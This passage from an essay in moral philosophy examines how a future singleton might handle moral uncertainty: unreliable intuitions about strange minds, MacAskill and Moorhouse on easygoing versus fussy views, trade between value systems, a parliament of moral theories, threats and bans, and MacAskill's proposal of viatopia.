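Small changes in description can strongly affect these judgements. Paperclips sound worthless, and according to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky uses them partly to discourage sympathy. If the aliens carved a different symbol on each clip to remember someone who had died, many people would probably like them more. This would be a reasonable response to a new fact, but it would also suggest that people had been guessing at the aliens' inner lives from the word "paperclip".

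The stipulations are also hard to keep in mind. If a robot begs for its life, most of us will find it hard to believe that it feels nothing, even if we have been told it is unconscious. Our sympathy might be a response to something morally important about agency, or it might be a habit we learned from creatures who feel pain when they scream. We can't tell which from the robot example, because we would react the same way in either case.

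Scale causes a different problem. Carlsmith's tolerance for a yard full of paperclips rests on familiar cases, since most people have known neighbours with odd hobbies. Nobody has similar experience with the ownership of galaxies, and his dismay at galaxies full of paperclips depends on how much value those galaxies could otherwise hold. Someone who thinks a few flourishing planets are almost as good as a billion will feel much less dismay, and the story of the sect gives them no reason to change their mind.

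The judgement about the Babyeaters' children is more secure than any about the unconscious robots. It doesn't depend on whether the children are made of crystal or what their parents believe, and it would be much the same if there were ten of them or ten billion. It also resembles judgements people make about real children. No familiar case supports a verdict on the robots in the same way, so a singleton would be unwise to make an irreversible decision based on an intuition about them.

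## Moral uncertainty and trade between value systems

A singleton that distrusts its intuitions about strange minds has a reason to leave room for such minds even if variety has no value in itself. It may be wrong about what is valuable, and a future with several kinds of life is less likely to exclude the right kind entirely. The singleton's citizens may also disagree about values, and they can bargain even when each is sure that the others are mistaken.

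In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) draw on both reasons to explain how the far future could go well. They ask whether people will come to agree about what is best, and what could still go right if they don't.

### Easygoing and fussy views

A mistake about value is worse the more of a future's value it destroys. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value with gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction is as good as the second for certain. A future is "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. Mostly great futures are fairly likely on an easygoing moral view, even if nobody makes a special effort to bring about the best outcome, while on a fussy view their chance is very low, say less than 1%.

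Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in our solar system. Everyone is very happy, free to do almost anything harmless, and able to choose among many cultures. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their argument, compares a guarantee of this utopia with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Intuitively, they strongly prefer the utopia, but the gamble is better on a linear view. Our descendants could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on that view even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

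A small share of resources can almost fully satisfy a satiable view, but a small amount of bad can also greatly reduce the value of a future on such a view. Suppose a view caps the total value of good things and the total disvalue of bad things at the same magnitude, then adds the two. If one happy solar system gets halfway to the cap on good, one miserable solar system gets halfway to the cap on bad. A civilisation that filled every reachable galaxy with happiness would then lose half its value if one part in 10²² of its resources, roughly one star system's worth, went to misery.

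The view becomes easygoing if it subtracts the bad from the good before it applies the ceiling, but it then implausibly counts a future as mostly great when it contains a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of equally intense happiness and one common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible views are easygoing.

### Why reflection may not bring agreement

If everyone who thought for long enough reached the correct moral view and acted on it, a singleton wouldn't need diversity to find out what was best. Even a dictator might reach that view with time and good advice. MacAskill was surprised by how many people he talked to believed something like this, including some who doubt that there are objective moral truths. He and Moorhouse think such agreement is unlikely.

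People agree about a great deal now partly because health, wealth and freedom help with almost any goal. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good, can support the same hospital as someone who thinks people's lives go well when they get what they want. But if they could redesign minds, the hedonist might create beings who felt uniform bliss and wanted hardly anything, and the other person might see little good in those beings' lives.

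People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences in their values could grow as they do more. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles. Forty years of survey data, whichever way values moved, are therefore weak evidence of where much longer reflection would lead.

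MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that agreement is doubtful whether or not there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people avoid learning it, or learn it and carry on as before. If there aren't, different people have no reason to arrive at exactly the same moral views. Even two convinced hedonists would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. In a longer essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such agreement to picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

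Superintelligent advisers might not help enough. They could correct errors of fact and logic, but people may choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, or ignore advice they dislike. Someone about to buy their partner a birthday present would probably still buy it, even if they suspected that a thousand years of ethical reflection would make them spend the money on strangers.

Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. The Forethought essay puts the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Much richer people might spend their wealth on collecting galaxies or building ever more shrines to themselves.

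This pessimism depends on fussy views being correct. On such views rough agreement is worth little, because two hedonists with slightly different ideas of bliss would each regard the other's galaxies as mostly wasted. If easygoing views are correct instead, rough agreement is enough, and people may already have it.

The same argument weakens a common reason for excluding alien minds, that humans would eventually agree with one another but not with aliens. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this less plausible than either hardly anyone agreeing or something about the world leading humans, aliens and machines to the same view. If hardly anyone would agree, a singleton couldn't secure agreement by admitting only humans. If all kinds of minds would be led to the same view, the asteroid sorters might come to share it too.

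### Trade between people who disagree

MacAskill and Moorhouse are most hopeful about partial agreement, in which a minority might reach the right view, want to use most of their resources to do good, and then trade with everybody else. This minority would be at least one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

A small group can get much of what it wants through trade if others value those things less. The Forethought essay gives the example of a multi-millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He could acquire most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have his money. In a moral trade, the parties want to improve the world. For example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. Tomasik had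 already argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) that people who mainly want to reduce suffering could gain more from such deals than from a winner-takes-all fight.

Trade between value systems could produce enormous gains on a cosmic scale. Most people might want something like the common-sense utopia, while a small minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other accessible galaxies, and each would get very nearly the best future it could imagine.

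The asteroid sorters would be excellent trading partners because they want rocks, while most people want planets or starlight. They could give up any claim to the stars in return for a few asteroid belts, as long as they didn't want every belt in the universe. Joyless workers who own nothing would have nothing to trade, so someone else would have to care enough about them to offer their employers something in return for relieving them. This might not take much if the employers were nearly indifferent. Trade therefore preserves the ways of life that people with resources want to preserve, which may not be the ones that deserve it.

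Linear views are harder to reconcile, because their supporters always want more resources, and giving a galaxy to one leaves less for the others. Supporters of two such views can still gain from trade if the same resources can serve both. A hedonist and someone who prizes wisdom might build a society of people who are both blissful and wise, and each get most of what they want. But people with very similar values may find no compromise. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but serve different gods, neither wants a temple to the other's god. Either would find it easier to trade with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

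Because wealth may leave many people with linear preferences, the share of resources held by those with the right values matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. So if one person in a thousand is an altruist, about one in a hundred of those with linear preferences will be.

MacAskill estimates that the future, if humanity survives, is worth 5–10% of what it could be. His earlier estimate was below 1%, and he raised it in large part because of the possibility of partial agreement and trade. The estimate excludes the risk of suffering on a vast scale, which he calls "a big caveat".

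### What a small reservation is worth

A single decision-maker can use similar reasoning without trading with anyone. Suppose a singleton has a credence of 0.4 in a satiable view, on which all that matters is a good society in the Milky Way. It has a credence of 0.3 in each of two linear views, A and B, on which the universe should be filled with different things. What is valuable on A is worthless on B, and vice versa. On each view, extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. The singleton evaluates a future by multiplying its score on each view by the credence in that view and adding the results.

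| Use of resources | If the satiable view is right | If A is right | If B is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Everything to the satiable view | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Milky Way to the satiable view, the rest to A | 1 | Nearly 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Milky Way to the satiable view, the rest split between A and B | 1 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | 0.7 |

Reserving one galaxy more than doubles the expected value compared with giving everything to A. Splitting the other galaxies evenly doesn't raise the expected value further, but it guarantees at least half the possible value, whereas giving them all to A leaves a 30% chance that the future is worthless. A cautious singleton might therefore split them, while one that cared only about expected value would be indifferent. If the second singleton came to think A slightly more likely than B, it would give all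 the other galaxies to A.

The example supports a lopsided diversity, with many small regions set aside in a universe mostly devoted to one thing. A thousand satiable views with a galaxy each would use one part in 20 million of the total. Some of these regions could go to non-eudaimonic lives, provided the singleton had some credence in a view that valued them. The calculation changes if those lives are actively bad according to another view. If one view favors including a colony of placid clerks and another counts it as a moral disaster, more space cannot resolve the conflict.

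(Some of the singleton's credence might also go to views on which variety is good in itself. According to Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill has been developing one, the "saturation view", on which copies of the same kind of life add less and less. The case for reservations doesn't need it.)

The contested step is putting all three views on a common scale. By giving each view's best future a value of 1, the singleton assumed that equally much is at stake on all of them. Moral theories don't come with a shared unit, so it could instead have assumed, for example, that one ideal galaxy is worth the same on every view. The best future would then be worth 1 on the satiable view and 20 billion on each linear view. Reserving the Milky Way would still be worthwhile, but only slightly, since it would gain 0.4 and lose 0.3 out of an expected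 total of about six billion.

The choice of scale matters even more for unlikely views. On the first scale, a satiable view with a credence of one in a billion would get its galaxy, because taking one galaxy from A lowers expected value by only 0.3/20 billion. On the second, it would need a credence above 0.3. The choice of units alone can therefore determine whether a singleton should make room for a thousand improbable ideals or almost none.

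Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first scale because they think it has absurd implications. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using the first scale would then have had to give linear views less than a billionth of their former weight in decisions about things of a fixed size, such as whether to save a city. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give linear views more influence. But these methods favour different options in some choices between a safe, good future and a gamble on a superb one, and Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion about which to use.

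### A parliament of moral theories

One way to avoid the common scale is to imagine delegates for each moral theory bargaining with one another. Bostrom (2009) sketched this idea as a metaphor that he didn't think was exactly right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) developed it into a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates can trade votes and propose compromises before voting. They believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This false belief gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small parties, because it makes any option with votes seem to have a chance of winning.

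Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie she would enjoy most. She has 30% credence in a view that also counts pigs but not clams, which favours linguine with clams, and 10% in one that counts all animals, which favours lentil curry. The remaining 20% goes to a rule against ever eating pork. If she followed her most likely theory, she would eat the pie. If she picked the dish most likely to be permissible, she would have the linguine. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, which few delegates would rank first but none would strongly oppose.

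In the singleton's parliament, the satiable view has 40 delegates and A and B have 30 each. If each delegation votes for its own plan, the satiable plan has a 40% chance of success and the others have 30% each. The satiable delegates don't care about the other galaxies, so they can offer their support in return for a guaranteed Milky Way. If A and B then divide the rest equally, the satiable delegates get everything they want and the linear delegations get about half each, which they prefer to a 30% chance of everything.

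Unlike expected value, the bargain gives the singleton a reason to divide the galaxies. The division may be uneven, since B would accept any share above 30% and the satiable delegates might side with A. But B will get something, whereas under ordinary majority voting the satiable view and A could combine their 70 votes and leave it with nothing. A theory on which the stakes are astronomically high also gets no extra influence, because its number of delegates depends only on its credence.

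Deciding this way has drawbacks. With three options and three equally large parties, two thirds of the delegates may prefer the first option to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. Newberry and Ord also point out that if the parliament takes decisions one at a time, it can end up with a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series it could have had. A theory's delegates might gladly have conceded an early vote they cared little about to win a later one that mattered to them. Deciding everything in a single vote solves this but makes the vote impossibly complicated. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) use formal bargaining theory to analyse the delegates' negotiations.

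A moral parliament also represents different interests from a real negotiation. If the asteroid sorters claim only that they love sorting, not that it is morally best, no delegate in the singleton's imaginary parliament would defend sorting for its own sake. Delegates for theories that value the sorters' happiness or wishes could defend the sorters, but might accept replacing sorting with another pastime that the sorters enjoyed as much. In a real negotiation, the sorters could speak for themselves, and their influence would depend on what they owned.

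### Threats

People who can bargain can also make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can offer to treat her animals well in return for something that matters little to him. She can also breed animals and threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her what she wants. The Forethought essay notes that Bob will then probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

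Threats can make a plural world worse than a uniform one. Suppose various groups use 99% of all resources well, and the other 1% goes to carrying out threats. If a unit of resources can produce a hundred times as much harm as good, the result is 99 units of good and 100 of harm. The outcome would have been slightly better if a single group had seized everything and filled the universe with worthless but painless paperclips. These figures are invented, but many views give bad things more weight than good ones, and some bad things may take fewer resources to produce.

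Even threats that nobody carries out could transfer resources to people with worse values. Those with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others and the most upset by threats of cruelty, so they could lose most of what they own to extortion.

A singleton seems well placed to stop extortion, since it could outlaw it and refuse to enforce contracts signed under threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether the parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether it would last. They have not studied threats in depth, and other researchers publish little, partly because spreading knowledge of the subject may make threats more likely. This is a serious gap in the case for moral trade, which may depend more on preventing threats than on anything else.

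### Bans and concentrated power

A majority can do great damage without threatening anybody, by forbidding what it doesn't want. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelics, which a hedonist might consider some of the best things money can buy. If a majority in the worked example forbade the society that the satiable view wanted in the Milky Way, the expected value would fall from 0.7 to 0.3, although the majority might gain almost nothing from the ban. Non-eudaimonic lives would be easy to ban, since most voters would find them pointless and wouldn't miss them. Some bans are right, such as a ban on creating minds to suffer, so a constitution can't rule them all out. It could at least require evidence of harm, not just disgust or bafflement.

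Concentrated power is dangerous for a similar reason. If one person in a hundred holds the right view and one randomly chosen person rules, there is a 1% chance that everything goes well and a 99% chance that nearly everything is lost. If power is spread evenly, people with the right view control 1% of it for certain. The two arrangements are equally good if 1% of power yields 1% of the possible value. But trade may let a small group achieve much more than 1% of that value, in which case spreading power is better. OscarD, a reader, put the argument this way in reply to MacAskill and Moorhouse, and MacAskill agreed that it was what they had meant.

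The argument is about who holds power rather than the number of governments, since a democratic singleton could spread power widely and a divided world could consist of a few dictatorships. MacAskill also thinks real dictators are much worse than a randomly chosen person, because those who win power struggles are often ruthless, and once in power they hear little criticism.

### When the uncertainty ends

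Hedging makes sense only under uncertainty. If the singleton in the example learned for certain that A was right, taking back B's galaxies would raise the value of the future from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Moral uncertainty would then give it no reason to leave those galaxies as they were.

A trade can still bind the parties after the moral uncertainty is resolved. If B's supporters own half the galaxies under an agreement, A's supporters have no right to take them just because the argument is over. Any conscious beings living there would also have claims of their own. A singleton that wanted to be able to change course would therefore do better to lend the galaxies to B's supporters than to give them away, and it should think hard before letting anyone populate them.

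B would prefer a permanent guarantee. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent machines to make cheap, unbreakable contracts possible, which is much of why they are hopeful about trade. An unbreakable contract would protect B from being cheated, but it is also a form of lock-in, because it would prevent everyone from correcting a mistake. The parties could agree to review the terms every thousand years, but each would have to worry about what the others might do at the next review.

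Permanently fixing the present mix of ways of life would be lock-in too, however diverse the mix. It would preserve today's credences and distribution of wealth, including the parts that arose by accident. If people later found out that the clerks who seemed placid were miserable, a guarantee that there would always be clerks would oblige someone to keep creating such people.

The Forethought essay points out that the timing of a bargain can greatly change its result. People who aren't yet rich might settle for a comfortable life and leave distant galaxies to those who care about them. Once they are very rich, they may want the galaxies as well. This is a reason to make a deal early, while they would accept less. But people also know less early on, and later generations might want to use the universe differently from how the deal divided it.

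### Viatopia and the cost of waiting

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes viatopia as an aim for the transition to superintelligent AI. A viatopia is an intermediate stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. It resembles a good education for a teenager who has no idea what career to choose. MacAskill contrasts this aim with designing a perfect society, which past thinkers have done badly, and with fixing urgent problems one at a time, which helps little when many arrive together.

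MacAskill's provisional list of features for a viatopia includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. A viatopia should also keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. One version is the "long reflection", which he and Toby Ord promoted earlier, in which humanity makes itself safe and then takes time to work out what the best society would be.

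A society can keep many futures possible without having many ways of life now. It can keep the option of creating placid clerks by storing instructions for making them, much as a seed bank keeps the option of growing an old variety of wheat. Some traditions might need living communities, because people learn them by living among others who practise them, and they would be hard to revive from records. Creating a new kind of conscious mind removes an option, because once a billion asteroid sorters exist, nobody can decently decide that there should never have been any. A viatopia therefore has a reason to protect the kinds of life that already exist and to be slow to create large populations of new ones.

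Waiting means losing galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying them out of reach. The loss matters little on satiable views, but on linear views every lost galaxy reduces the value that can be achieved, so their supporters would press to settle distant galaxies early. Letting them do so in exchange for their patience at home would be a risky trade, because settlers who left before the reflection had finished would take their unexamined values with them, and it might be impossible to call them back.

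A viatopia, as MacAskill defines it, therefore supports a long delay. Its diversity serves a purpose, partly the one Mill gave to experiments in living, but only until people know what they want. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that reflection probably won't bring agreement, people may never reach that point. They would eventually have to choose between reflecting for ever and dividing the galaxies among themselves. Either choice could preserve many ways of life for a very long time, because nobody would have found a conclusion that everyone could accept.

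The delay also needs protection, so MacAskill wants viatopian structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. This means he too would fix something in place. He told Wiblin that the model is the convention that wrote the United States Constitution, which locked in a way of making decisions and left later generations free to experiment. But even a decision procedure favours some ways of life over others. A procedure that rewards good arguments, for example, suits philosophers better than monks who have taken a vow of silence. And if a clause could never be amended, its authors' mistakes would affect every later decision.
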